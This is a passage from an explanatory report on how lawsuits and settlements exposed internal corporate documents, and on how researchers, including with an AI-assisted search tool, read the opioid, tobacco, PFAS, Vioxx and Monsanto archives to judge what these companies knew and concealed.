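McKinsey, a consulting firm that advised Purdue Pharma and other opioid makers, agreed in 2021 to publish internal documents when it settled opioid claims with most US states. The drug makers Insys and Mallinckrodt turned over documents through their bankruptcies. UCSF and Johns Hopkins University run the online archive that holds all three collections, including more than 100,000 documents from McKinsey and over a million from Mallinckrodt.

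Purdue's own files would be far larger than these. Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family, must make more than 30 million documents public, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid Settlement Now in Effect*. Cole Schotz, a law firm with a partner on the board overseeing the release, gives a figure of about 100 million pages in *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named*. The two figures agree if a document averages a little over three pages. The Minneapolis depository, set up in 1995, took about 26 years to grow almost that large.

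As of May 2026, the Purdue repository was planned but not yet built. The company ceased operations on 1 May, when its bankruptcy ended, according to a Purdue Pharma press release. Four days later, Sullivan (2026), in *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named*, reported that groups of opioid claimants had chosen their representatives on the board, whose 14 members were to oversee building the repository.

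### Writing a settlement that informs the public

If Ruth Keller settled her paint-stripper case, the agreement would probably not require the manufacturer to publish the rat study, because the manufacturer would offer less money if it had to. Governments negotiated or won most of the terms described above, and the rest came from bankruptcies in which the company had little left to protect.

Suppose instead that her state's attorney general sued the manufacturer and wanted the study published. If the settlement exempted any "confidential" business information from release, as the Master Settlement Agreement did, the manufacturer could promise to release its files and still withhold the rat study. A narrower exemption would help, but the company would still decide first which documents it covered. The attorney general would therefore want a public privilege log listing each withheld document,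 so that somebody could challenge the company's decision.

The settlement would also need a deadline for delivering documents. Companies in the Minnesota settlement had 30 days to deliver each new production, so anyone could tell when they were late. North Carolina's experience with Juul suggests that a dispute over a few documents can delay the rest, so a sensible clause would require the company to release the undisputed documents while the dispute continued.

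Two million pages about solvents aren't much use in a warehouse with a bad index, and a company has no reason to make a good one. The 2011 tobacco order addressed this partly by requiring the companies to pay a library to index the documents. An independent copy also preserves the archive after the company's obligation to maintain it ends.

A clause that imposes a continuing duty to make documents public is more useful when new lawsuits are likely. The manufacturer might face claims from thousands of other customers, whose lawyers would demand files that the state never asked for. The clause would make those files public too. It would add much less in the case of Purdue, which no longer exists.

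### Searching millions of pages

Researchers usually explore these archives by "snowball" searching. They start with an obvious phrase, then search for the people, organisations and code names that appear in the results. *Tobacco industry attempts to frame smoking as a 'disability'* describes one such search. The researchers began with "Americans with Disabilities Act", then followed names and lawsuits through the archive until they stopped finding anything new. They also used the sequential numbers that lawyers stamp on each page during production to find neighbouring documents, since a memo with a meaningless title may sit next to the report it discusses. In all, they retrieved about 5,300 documents.

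Searches on broader subjects return far more documents. For *The Tobacco Industry and Pesticide Regulations*, researchers found nearly 300,000, and one researcher cut these to about 2,000 by reading the index entries and discarding duplicates and irrelevant items. A small team probably had no other practical way to do this, but a bad index entry could have led the researcher to discard a relevant document.

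Keyword searches also depend on knowing the company's internal terms. Some BAT papers used "zephyr" to mean cancer, so a search for "cancer" would miss them. Even when researchers find documents describing a plan, the record may not show what effect it had. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* traces how companies coordinated what they presented to a scientific committee, but concludes that the documents couldn't establish whether the presentations had changed the committee's report.

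The other difficulty is that lawyers requested these documents to win cases, not to give a fair picture of an industry. Minnesota's lawyers copied a small share of them, about 380,000 pages, for their trial, and the CDC's *About the Minnesota Select Set* describes how the US public health agency put that selection online. It was much easier to use than the full collection, and Weigum and Ravnitzky found that lawyers in other states did little searching beyond it. A reader who knows only those pages will see a higher proportion of misconduct to routine business than the companies' files contain.

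Other gaps in the record make companies' conduct look better than it was. Tobacco companies have a history of destroying documents, and *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a study of the industry's international lobbying groups, treats its findings as conservative for that reason. Companies that escaped large lawsuits also disclosed much less. Japan Tobacco was not part of the Master Settlement Agreement, and *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in China* counts only 24 lawsuits related to the company by May 2008, compared with 3,329 against British American Tobacco by the end of 2007. The archives are therefore a poor basis for ranking companies by how badly they behaved.

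### Using AI to read the archives

In 2026 Akselrad and Proctor introduced INDRA, a research tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude. It covers the UCSF library, which has grown to about 150 million pages, and other collections, including ToxicDocs, an archive of chemical industry documents.

Researchers can search INDRA in several ways. If they ask a question in ordinary language, an AI agent finds likely documents using a map of connections between people, companies, chemicals and other subjects. It passes the documents in batches to six or more agents, which read them and write a joint report. This kind of search can find a memo about "plasticizer leaching" for someone who asked about "phthalate migration". Searching for exact words works better for codes such as "YAS", the cigarette makers' abbreviation for "young adult smoker", which Akselrad and Proctor say was a euphemism for teenagers.

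The researcher then chooses a set of documents to question in detail. The model can't search the web or open documents outside that set. It has to label statements that come from its training or its own interpretation, and a separate non-AI program checks each quotation against the scanned text. INDRA also limits how much material the model processes at once, because language models become less reliable when given too much.

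Akselrad and Proctor compared INDRA with Claude Sonnet 5 working from the same documents without these safeguards. INDRA made up significantly less and attributed fewer claims to documents that didn't support them. As the number of documents grew, the unassisted model gave confident wrong answers, whereas INDRA gave no answer when it was uncertain.

They also tried INDRA on three historical questions. One concerned the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", a series of conferences at which the industry taught its employees and allies how to talk about smoking. A search for the name returned 2,936 documents, or 1,063 without duplicates. To fit the model's limit, they then dropped the largest files, mostly trial transcripts and indexes, and anything later than the last conference, which left 430. From these, INDRA could identify who attended, which law firms took part most often and what the students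 heard about cancer (that it was still an open question). It can also work through the leftover documents in further batches.

The quotation check can confirm that a sentence appears in a memo, but not that its writer was being honest. The check also depends on the quality of the scan. Akselrad and Proctor suspect that some of the most damaging documents are among the hardest to read, because illegible or foreign-language pages more easily slipped past the companies' lawyers during production. INDRA warns users when a page's text is poor, and they then have to read the original.

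## What did the PFAS lawsuits reveal that regulators had not been told?

People living near DuPont's Washington Works plant in West Virginia didn't know for years that a chemical from the plant was in their drinking water, and regulators relied largely on DuPont for information about it. The residents had much less information than the smokers who sued tobacco companies after published studies had linked cigarettes to cancer.

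PFOA, which DuPont called C8, is one of the PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that repel oil and water and barely break down in the environment. DuPont began using PFOA to make Teflon in 1951. It bought the chemical from 3M, which also made a close relative called PFOS and sold the stain repellent Scotchgard. PFOA leaves the body so slowly that more than half of it is still in a person's blood after four years.

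### A farmer's lawsuit

In 1998 Wilbur Tennant, a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying, sued DuPont over waste it had dumped near his land. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, later said he had never heard of PFOA until he came across the name in a letter from DuPont to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). He said he then asked for everything the company had on the substance and got the files only after going to the judge.

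*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) reports that DuPont dumped more than 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA, which seeped into the ground and reached the Ohio River and local water supplies. Tennant settled in 2001 for an undisclosed sum, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dupont case*.

On 6 March 2001, Bilott sent the EPA copies of DuPont's documents. *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure*, by the agency's head of enforcement (Nakayama, 2005), describes what the EPA learned from them. In 1981 DuPont had studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta. Until Bilott's letter arrived, the EPA had seen only animal data on this. The EPA also learned that tap water in homes near the plant had exceeded DuPont's own safety guideline.

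Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to tell the EPA immediately when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical poses a substantial risk. This was supposed to let the EPA learn of such risks without a private lawyer's help. But the company decides first whether its information meets that test, and the EPA can't easily challenge a decision about a study it doesn't know exists.

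### What DuPont knew and what it told people

The entries below come from Gaber and colleagues, Nakayama, and Bilott's testimony to Congress in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *The Devil They Knew* (2019).

| Inside DuPont | What DuPont told others |
|---|---|
| 1978–79: liver tests are borderline high in 60 per cent of 31 exposed workers; two dogs die after a single dose | 1980, memo shared with 3M: C8 "has a lower toxicity, like table salt" |
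| 1981: of eight babies born to exposed workers, two have eye or facial defects | 1981, to workers: "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont" |
| 1981: blood samples show PFOA passing from mother to fetus | 1997, to the EPA: DuPont leaves this out when the agency asks for "known toxicological information" |
| 1984–91: PFOA turns up in public drinking water, then in home tap water above DuPont's guideline of one part per billion | 1991, draft press release: "no known toxic or ill health effects in humans at concentration levels detected" |
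| 1988: after finding testicular tumours in rats, DuPont classes PFOA as a possible human carcinogen | 2000, through a local water utility: DuPont has data supporting its view that its guidelines protect health |

Some of these findings were much stronger than others. Two cases of birth defects among eight babies are too few to show that PFOA was the cause, so DuPont's denial may have been literally true. But Gaber and colleagues found that the company didn't tell its workers about the two babies, and that it described moving women out of exposed jobs as a precaution. The liver results were also uncertain, as DuPont's doctor noted. The company then had the samples retested and adopted the laboratory range that counted more results as normal.

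DuPont has less excuse for its silence about the water, because its repeated tests showed that people were drinking water with contamination above the company's own guideline.

### The 2005 penalty

The EPA brought a case against DuPont in 2004 and settled it in December 2005. DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called it the largest administrative penalty in the agency's history. Seven of the eight counts were for failing to report substantial risks, and the other was for an incomplete answer DuPont gave in 1997.

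In theory, the law allowed a far larger penalty. Nakayama calculated a maximum of about $183.8 million for withholding the placenta data alone, counting each day from June 1981 to March 2001, with the first 5,709 days at $25,000 each and the next 1,495 at $27,500. DuPont's penalty for all eight counts was less than 6 per cent of that.

The EPA settled for so little partly because it might have won even less at a hearing. If the judge had decided that the missing data hadn't directly disrupted the agency's work, the EPA's penalty policy would have divided the maximum by 30, leaving about $6.1 million. A five-year time limit on penalties could have cut the maximum to $16.6 million. The EPA had also weakened its case on the tap water in the 1990s by offering companies a settlement programme for late reports. The judge reported "great difficulty making sense" of the programme's documents.

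DuPont admitted no liability, ENR reported, and a spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting rules differently from the EPA (*DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005)). DuPont was also ready to argue that the 1981 blood data only confirmed animal results it had already submitted. That argument is weak because animal studies can't settle whether a chemical crosses the placenta in people. During the negotiations, DuPont gave the EPA 41 boxes of material on PFOA, most of which the agency already had, but the boxes also contained three unreported rat studies, which became three of the eight counts.

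In September 2004, while the case was under way, Bilott sent the EPA further evidence, the blood results of twelve people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, against a national average of about 5.

### The settlement that paid for a study

Bilott had meanwhile helped bring a class action, *Leach v. DuPont*, for people who had drunk the contaminated water. DuPont's files showed what the company had suspected, but they couldn't show whether PFOA in drinking water made people ill, and there was little independent research on that question.

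In 2004, DuPont and the residents suing it over PFOA in their drinking water agreed to a settlement that paid for health research. A West Virginia court approved it in February 2005. The two sides chose three epidemiologists to form the C8 Science Panel, which had to decide whether each disease had a "probable link" to PFOA, meaning that a link was more likely than not. Class members couldn't sue over injuries until the panel finished.

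If the panel found a probable link between PFOA and a disease, DuPont could no longer deny in a class member's case that PFOA can cause it, according to *The C8 Science Panel* by HPCBD, the class's lawyers. DuPont might also have to pay up to $235 million for medical monitoring. Class members would lose the right to sue over any disease for which the panel found no probable link.

Bilott told Congress that the panel analysed data from more than 69,000 people and carried out over a dozen new studies. The work took seven years and cost more than $30 million. By October 2012 the panel had found probable links to six conditions, listed in HPCBD's *Science Panel Reports and Findings*:

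- kidney cancer
- testicular cancer
- ulcerative colitis
- thyroid disease
- high blood pressure caused by pregnancy
- high cholesterol

DuPont's rats had developed testicular tumours decades earlier, so the animal evidence was a good warning of that disease. It was a worse guide to liver disease. In 1961 the company's chief toxicologist found that enlarged livers were the most sensitive sign of harm in rats, but the panel found no probable link between PFOA and liver disease in people.

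For diseases other than the six it found probably linked to PFOA, the panel could conclude only that the evidence then available didn't make a link probable. The class's lawyers overstate this finding when they say the panel "definitively excluded" those diseases. In 2016 the US National Toxicology Program presumed PFOA to be a hazard to the human immune system, an effect that isn't among the panel's six.

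More than 3,500 people brought injury claims based on the panel's findings. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off two years earlier, settled them for $670.7 million, an average of roughly $190,000 each. The earlier class settlement that created the panel had produced public research that people outside West Virginia could also use, whereas settlements usually let both sides avoid finding out who was right. Sick class members had to wait years for that research.

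At the 2019 hearing, DuPont's representative said he hadn't been at the company when it allegedly suppressed research, and that the "new DuPont" didn't make PFAS. The president of the Chemours division that did make them complained that DuPont had designed the Chemours spin-off to shed its liabilities.

### Thirty-nine documents

Bilott gave some of the documents he had obtained to the makers of a film and to the UCSF archive. Gaber and colleagues read all 39 documents, which date from 1961 to 2006. They looked for six methods that other industries had used to influence science, such as suppressing unfavourable results and funding favourable research. To compare what the companies knew with what had been published, they also searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on PFAS toxicity published by 2002. The search returned 595 results, only 66 from before 1980.

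They found evidence of four of the six methods. The most common was not publishing unfavourable research, and they say the companies exerted influence "more by the production of silence than by the manufacture of doubt". Tobacco companies had to cast doubt on published studies, but DuPont and 3M had less need to because outsiders had published so little about PFAS.

The companies probably knew that PFAS were toxic to animals ten or twenty years before the public health community did. The paper exaggerates this gap in its main claim, which is that the companies knew PFAS were toxic by 1970, forty years ahead. The 1970 evidence is a DuPont memo citing laboratory results that showed C8 to be "highly toxic when inhaled", while the later date appears to refer to the Science Panel's findings about human disease. Published animal studies from the 1980s, which the paper itself reviews, reported liver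 damage and tumours, and one group of researchers warned in that decade that PFOA might be "a severe health risk".

The collection is also very small, and a plaintiffs' lawyer had gathered it. Gaber and colleagues reply that they were looking for examples of particular tactics, not counting how often companies used them. That answers the objection for the tactics they found, but their failure to find two others is weak evidence that companies didn't use them. Documents from another lawsuit contained evidence of one of the two.

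### Minnesota v. 3M

Minnesota sued 3M in December 2010 for contaminating groundwater near the Twin Cities with PFAS waste. Swanson (2019), in *Testimony of Lori Swanson*, says the case involved 27 million pages of documents and about 200 depositions. She was the state's attorney general at the time, so her summary gives the plaintiff's side, but she attached some of the documents. The case settled on 20 February 2018, as jury selection was starting. 3M agreed to pay $850 million; the state's expert had estimated damages of $5 billion.

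No jury saw the evidence, but the attorney general's office posted the state's trial exhibits online. The Star Tribune's *3M's support for PFAS could cost taxpayers billions of dollars* reports that her office and a judge unsealed tens of thousands of pages of documents, less than half of one per cent of 27 million.

The most revealing exhibits concern human blood. Two scientists, Warren Guy and Donald Taves, had found a fluorine compound in blood samples from several American cities, and in August 1975 Guy telephoned 3M to ask whether Scotchgard might be the source. "We plead ignorance," a 3M employee wrote afterwards. By November, 3M's laboratory had matched the compound to PFOS. A chronology that 3M compiled in 1977 lists a meeting with the scientists and several later calls, but doesn't mention anyone telling them about the match. Guy and Taves continued to report that the compound was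 PFOA.

Swanson says 3M's lawyers advised the company in 1979 to conceal the compound's identity. The exhibit she cites is weaker evidence than her wording suggests, because it is a later timeline that gives the advice as one 3M chemist remembered it. However, he had worked on identifying the compound, so he was in a good position to know.

3M also found in 1976 that some of its workers had up to 1,000 times the normal level of fluorine compounds in their blood. Its medical director published a study of workers' blood in 1980, reporting no ill effects, so the company didn't keep the finding entirely secret. But it was slower to tell the government about other risks. Committee minutes from about the same period, described by the Star Tribune, show that members decided their evidence was too weak to report. A month later they "urgently recommended" reducing workers' exposure.

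The EPA learned some of this before Minnesota sued. In March 1999 Richard Purdy, a 3M environmental scientist, resigned and sent the agency a copy of his letter. He wrote that 3M had told the EPA about PFOS in animals' blood without mentioning that the animals included young eagles fed on fish from remote lakes. That detail suggested the chemical was spreading through the food chain. 3M gave the EPA this information two months later. In 2000 it sent the agency a list of more than 30 possible reporting violations, and in 2006 it paid a $1.5 million fine.

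The regulator already had many of the missing studies by 2010. Minnesota's case added evidence of how people at 3M had discussed the risks and decided what to disclose. Lawyers in an earlier lawsuit, *Palmer v. 3M*, had already received some of that evidence. A stamp on the 1975 memo shows that 3M produced it in that case under a protective order.

The files also described a plan from 2004–05 to "command the science" on PFAS, partly through "selective funding of outside research". This was one of the methods that Gaber and colleagues had not found in their 39 documents. A professor who edited journals and reviewed many PFAS papers advised 3M by email to keep "bad" papers out of the literature, because they could be hard to refute in court.

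More of the testimony became public in 2025, seven years after the settlement, when a Minneapolis television station reviewed hundreds of hours of video depositions (O'Neal, 2025, *3M timeline of toxicity*). In one deposition, a former head of research said the plan to "command" PFAS science was about "being the most knowledgeable in the science" (FOX 9, *3M strategy to 'command' PFAS science detailed in video depositions*). Swanson told the station that the plan was meant to keep 3M from being held accountable in court.

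3M settled without admitting guilt and said it had "never believed there is a PFC-related health problem", using an older name for PFAS (Insurance Journal (2018)). Its representative told Congress in 2019 that PFAS had still not been proven to cause human illness, seven years after the Science Panel reported probable links for PFOA. The company has also said that the released documents tell an "incomplete and misleading story", according to the Star Tribune. The state did choose those documents, and a single email can mislead, but the 1977 chronology is much harder to dismiss as taken out of context because 3M's own staff wrote it to summarize the company's work on fluorochemicals in blood.

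## How did lawsuits expose company influence on the published science of Vioxx and Roundup?

3M set out to influence PFAS research partly by choosing which outside scientists to fund. Merck, which made the painkiller Vioxx, and Monsanto, which made the weedkiller Roundup, also used a more direct method, in which their employees or hired writers worked on papers that journals published under academics' names. Lawsuits uncovered the drafts and emails that showed this. Those documents are good evidence of how the companies treated journals and their readers, but weaker evidence of whether the products hurt anyone.

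### Vioxx and heart attacks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx, also called rofecoxib, in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and swelling, but COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so long-term users of the older drugs often get ulcers. Vioxx blocks mainly COX-2. Because COX-1 also helps blood clot, researchers had reason to suspect in advance that patients on Vioxx might have more heart attacks than patients on naproxen.

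Merck compared Vioxx with naproxen in VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took naproxen and half took Vioxx, at twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, reported that the Vioxx group had about half as many serious stomach and gut problems. But 0.4 per cent of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, against 0.1 per cent of the naproxen group. The paper presented the difference as naproxen lowering the risk rather than Vioxx raising it.

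Merck attributed the difference in heart attacks to naproxen, which it said protects the heart much as aspirin does. VIGOR couldn't test this because it had no placebo group. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni et al., 2004) later pooled the observational studies of naproxen and found that it cut the risk of a heart attack by about 14 per cent. If this effect explained the whole difference, the Vioxx group would have had about 1.2 times as many heart attacks as the naproxen group, but it had four or five times as many.

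The FDA questioned Merck's account. In September 2001 it sent the company a warning letter about promotion that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings", according to a CBS News timeline. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, told PBS that Merck "really believed that the naproxen was protective" but that the agency remained sceptical. The FDA changed the label in April 2002, but Vioxx stayed on sale.

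The answer came from another Merck trial, APPROVe, which did have a placebo group and tested whether Vioxx could prevent bowel polyps. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported the results in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*. Heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events occurred in 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx and 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Allowing for how long each patient was in the study, the risk was nearly twice as high on Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

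### The three missing heart attacks

Patients were already suing by the time of the withdrawal. In November 2005, one of their lawsuits brought to light a Merck memo dated 5 July 2000, which showed that at least two of the VIGOR paper's authors had known about three heart attacks that the paper left out. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had published the paper, and three of its editors reported in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that the Vioxx group had suffered 20 heart attacks, not 17, compared with four in the naproxen group. The correction raised the Vioxx group's reported risk from 4.25 to 5 times that of the naproxen group.

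The missing cases mattered more for another claim in the paper. Bombardier and colleagues had reported that 4 per cent of participants had heart conditions for which they should have been taking aspirin, and that these people accounted for 38 per cent of the heart attacks. Among everyone else, the difference between the drugs wasn't statistically significant, which was reassuring for doctors whose patients had healthy hearts. But all three missing heart attacks were in this lower-risk group, and including them changed the count from nine against four to twelve against four. The difference still fell just short of significance, so including the missing cases would have weakened the reassurance without changing the result of the statistical test.

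The heart attacks themselves became public without the lawsuit. According to NPR's *Timeline* (2007), Merck reported them to the FDA on 13 October 2000, about six weeks before the article appeared, and the FDA posted the full data online in February 2001. Three cardiologists used those data that August to challenge Merck's explanation in another journal. Curfman and colleagues had known about the extra cases since 2001 but had assumed the authors learned of them too late to include them. The memo was dated four and a half months before publication, so the authors had time to revise the article.

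Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance. But the editors reaffirmed their concern in 2006, because the trial's cut-off date for heart attacks was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, and nobody had told the journal.

### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck also tested Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or milder memory problems. The published reports of two of these trials, 078 and 091, called the drug "well tolerated". They gave the numbers of deaths but no statistical analysis.

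*Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) compared the published articles on these trials with Merck's internal analyses and its submissions to the FDA. Kronmal, a biostatistician, had seen Merck's files while working for a plaintiff's lawyer. In April 2001, a Merck statistician had calculated that patients on Vioxx were about three times as likely to die as patients on placebo. The company's safety report to the FDA that July contained different numbers.

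| Trial | Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 091 | 13 deaths on Vioxx, 3 on placebo | 14 deaths on Vioxx, 8 on placebo |
| 078 | 21 deaths on Vioxx, 9 on placebo | 15 deaths on Vioxx, 9 on placebo |
| Both | 34 on Vioxx, 12 on placebo | 29 on Vioxx, 17 on placebo |

The numbers differ because Merck counted over different periods. Its statistician had used an intention-to-treat analysis, which follows all patients for the planned period even if they stop taking the pills. For trial 078, the report to the FDA used an on-treatment analysis, which stops counting 14 days after a patient's last dose. If someone stopped taking Vioxx because of chest pain and died a month later, only the statistician's analysis would include the death.

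Psaty and Kronmal accept that an on-treatment count can be better at detecting harm that occurs only while people take a drug, so using one isn't dishonest in itself. Merck's combination of methods is harder to defend, because both of its choices made Vioxx look safer. In trial 078, the on-treatment count left out six Vioxx deaths and no placebo deaths. In trial 091, Merck instead included deaths from the three months after the trial ended, which added five placebo deaths and one Vioxx death.

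In December 2001 the FDA asked Merck whether the trial's safety board and ethics committees knew about the excess deaths in trial 091, and whether it was ethical to continue trial 078. Merck answered that trial 078 had no safety board, and that it hadn't told the ethics committees because it didn't believe there was a safety issue. It described the differences as "most consistent with chance fluctuations". Yet for a meeting one month earlier, Merck had circulated slides showing that the risk of death on Vioxx was about two and a half times that on placebo, and that the probability of seeing a gap that large by chance alone was about one in a thousand.

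Trial 078 ran for about two more years, during which 20 more patients died in the Vioxx group and 12 in the placebo group. The FDA received the intention-to-treat figures in 2003, without detailed analysis.

Merck called the accusation that it had misrepresented the deaths "just plain wrong" and said it had given the FDA complete data. Psaty and Kronmal themselves reported that Merck had done so by 2003. That doesn't answer their complaint that the agency lacked the company's most worrying analysis while it was deciding what to do about the drug.

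Merck had turned over the trials' raw data files, so Kronmal could run his own analysis through to the end of both studies. He counted 57 deaths on Vioxx and 29 on placebo. Cancer deaths were almost equal, at 12 and 11, but 21 people on Vioxx had died of heart disease, against 6 on placebo. These data were more useful than memos because they gave direct evidence about the drug, which company emails rarely do. However, neither VIGOR nor APPROVe found a clear difference in total deaths, so the evidence that Vioxx doubled the death rate is weaker than the evidence that it causes heart attacks.

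### Who wrote the Vioxx papers?

*Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib*, by Ross and colleagues in the same issue of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, used the litigation files to study authorship. A ghostwriter writes much of a paper but isn't named as an author, while a guest author is named but did too little to deserve the credit.

The researchers identified about 250 relevant documents. They found that Merck employees, sometimes with a medical publishing company, often prepared clinical trial manuscripts and then recruited academics, who were frequently listed as first or second author. One draft report of trial 078 listed its first author as "External author?". Merck's marketing staff also planned review articles and paid publishing companies to write them. Such articles summarise existing research and can influence doctors who never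 read the original trials. An academic was often the only named author and was offered payment.

Ross and colleagues then looked at 96 published articles. Of the 24 reporting clinical trials, 22 disclosed Merck's financial support. Only 36 of the 72 review articles disclosed either the company's sponsorship or any payment to the author. These missing disclosures are more telling than the company's drafting, since a company's scientists will naturally write up a trial they ran, and readers can allow for this if it is disclosed.

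Merck lawyer Jim Fitzpatrick said the academics had helped draft and review the papers that carried their names, according to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*. Merck also objected to the researchers' connections. The Los Angeles Times' *Merck's use of ghostwriters criticized* reported that five of the six people who wrote the two papers had been paid consultants for plaintiffs. The sixth had testified to a Senate committee about the drug's risks.

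A rheumatologist raised a more specific objection after searching the same documents, which were in a public database. Writing in The Rheumatologist, the critic confirmed several cases of ghostwriting but concluded that Ross and colleagues had implicated innocent people. The only document containing one accused author's name was an unrelated person's grant request to a different drug company, and it merely cited one of the author's articles. This case shows that a name in a company's files can be very weak evidence against an author, but the critic checked only a small fraction of the authors, so we can't tell how many of the 96 articles were wrongly listed.

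### A trial that marketing wanted

In 1999 Merck began ADVANTAGE, a comparison of Vioxx and naproxen in more than 5,500 patients with osteoarthritis at 600 sites. *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial* (Hill, Ross and colleagues, 2008) concluded that the trial's main purpose was to get doctors used to prescribing a new drug. A seeding trial is a study that looks like research but mainly serves marketing.

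*Bad seed?* (2008), an article for people who oversee the ethics of medical research, describes a search of about a million documents from two Vioxx lawsuits. The researchers had access to the documents because they were preparing an expert witness for plaintiffs. They searched for terms such as "seeding trial" and "marketing", read about 2,000 results and kept about 100. One was a form nominating employees for an internal award, which listed as an aim of the trial getting an important group of doctors to try the product, to "accelerate uptake of Vioxx". In another, a Merck employee conceded that "seeding study" might be the right name for the trial, but added, "let's not call it that in our internal documents."

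Jonathan Edelman, a Merck scientist, replied that the employee worked in public affairs and didn't understand the term. He argued that the award form described real research in marketing language, and that the company's research committees had approved the trial because doctors still lacked evidence about how patients in ordinary practice would tolerate the drug.

Some of this is plausible. A search for "seeding trial" will find documents about seeding trials and can miss records of the protocol meetings where scientists discussed the study's design. Hill also thought the science was sound, although VIGOR was larger and better designed. A trial can serve science and marketing at once, so the documents don't settle which purpose came first. They are stronger evidence of concealment. Hill and colleagues found that Merck hid the marketing aim from patients, the doctors who recruited them and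 the ethics committees that approved the trial. Patients who accepted a new drug's risks to help answer a scientific question might have refused if they had known this.

### How the Monsanto Papers became public

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". People with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, began to sue Monsanto, mainly for failing to warn them. Judge Vince Chhabria oversaw the coordinated federal cases in San Francisco.

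Monsanto produced millions of pages and marked many documents confidential. Some entered the court's file when the plaintiffs' lawyers attached them to a motion to question Jess Rowland, a former EPA official who had led the agency's review of whether glyphosate causes cancer. The lawyers used Monsanto's emails to argue that he had been too close to the company. Monsanto asked for the documents to stay sealed. Judge Chhabria had already told the company that embarrassment was no reason to hide relevant documents, and he unsealed many of them in March 2017. Journalists called them the Monsanto Papers.

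That August, Baum, Hedlund, Aristei & Goldman, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, posted a second batch of more than 75 documents online without a judge's permission. Under the protective order, if one side challenged a confidentiality label, the other had 30 days to ask the court to keep it. The firm said Monsanto had missed the deadline. Monsanto answered that the 30 days had never started, because the firm had skipped the discussions the order required first. Chhabria rebuked the firm, but by then anyone could have copied the documents, and they stayed online.

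The plaintiffs' firm chose which documents to publish, and publishing them gave it an advantage with future jurors. Readers saw only its selection from the very large set of documents Monsanto produced, much as they saw a selection of the tobacco files when Minnesota's lawyers chose trial exhibits. Monsanto could have released more of its own documents to correct the picture, but that would have been a selection too.

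### The glyphosate review of 2000

The most damaging email concerned a long review of the evidence on glyphosate that Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro had published 15 years earlier, in April 2000. The review concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people under normal use. None of the three men worked for Monsanto.

In February 2015, a month before the IARC decision, a Monsanto employee considered how to get a new review written cheaply. He suggested that company staff could write parts of it and outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", according to California Insider. He added, "Recall that is how we handled Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000."

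This is a casual recollection from long afterwards, by someone arguing for saving money, but an older document supports it. In May 2000 a Monsanto executive thanked a group of employees for years of work on the paper, including data collection, writing and review. Monsanto denied ghostwriting and pointed out that the paper's acknowledgments thanked Monsanto scientists. But they were thanked for contributions such as exposure assessments and discussions, and a reader wouldn't have guessed that Monsanto employees had written any of the text.

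In 2025, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who studied how the 2000 review had been used, ranked it among the most-cited 0.1 per cent of papers on glyphosate. People kept citing it after the emails came out in 2017. The journal *Critical Reviews in Toxicology* attached expressions of concern to later glyphosate papers that Williams had co-written, but *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, which had published the 2000 review, did nothing.

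*Influential study on glyphosate safety retracted 25 years after publication* reports that the journal retracted the review on 28 November 2025. The documents had been public for eight years. Nestle (2026), a nutrition scholar who writes about the food industry, lists the editor's reasons, including possible undisclosed payments to the authors and uncertainty about which parts Monsanto's employees had written. The editor, Martin van den Berg, also criticised the science. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, he said the authors had based their conclusions on cancer "solely on unpublished studies from Monsanto" and had left out other long-term studies available at the time. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against the pesticide industry, but its quotations come from the retraction notice.

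Some toxicologists want the retraction reversed. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) asked for this in a July guest editorial, *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*. The signatories include university professors, consultants and industry employees. But a journal can retract a paper without finding a false result, and the authors' independence matters a great deal in a review article. Readers rely on the authors to decide which studies deserve attention, so they need to know if the manufacturer helped to decide.

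### Does misconduct show that a product is harmful?

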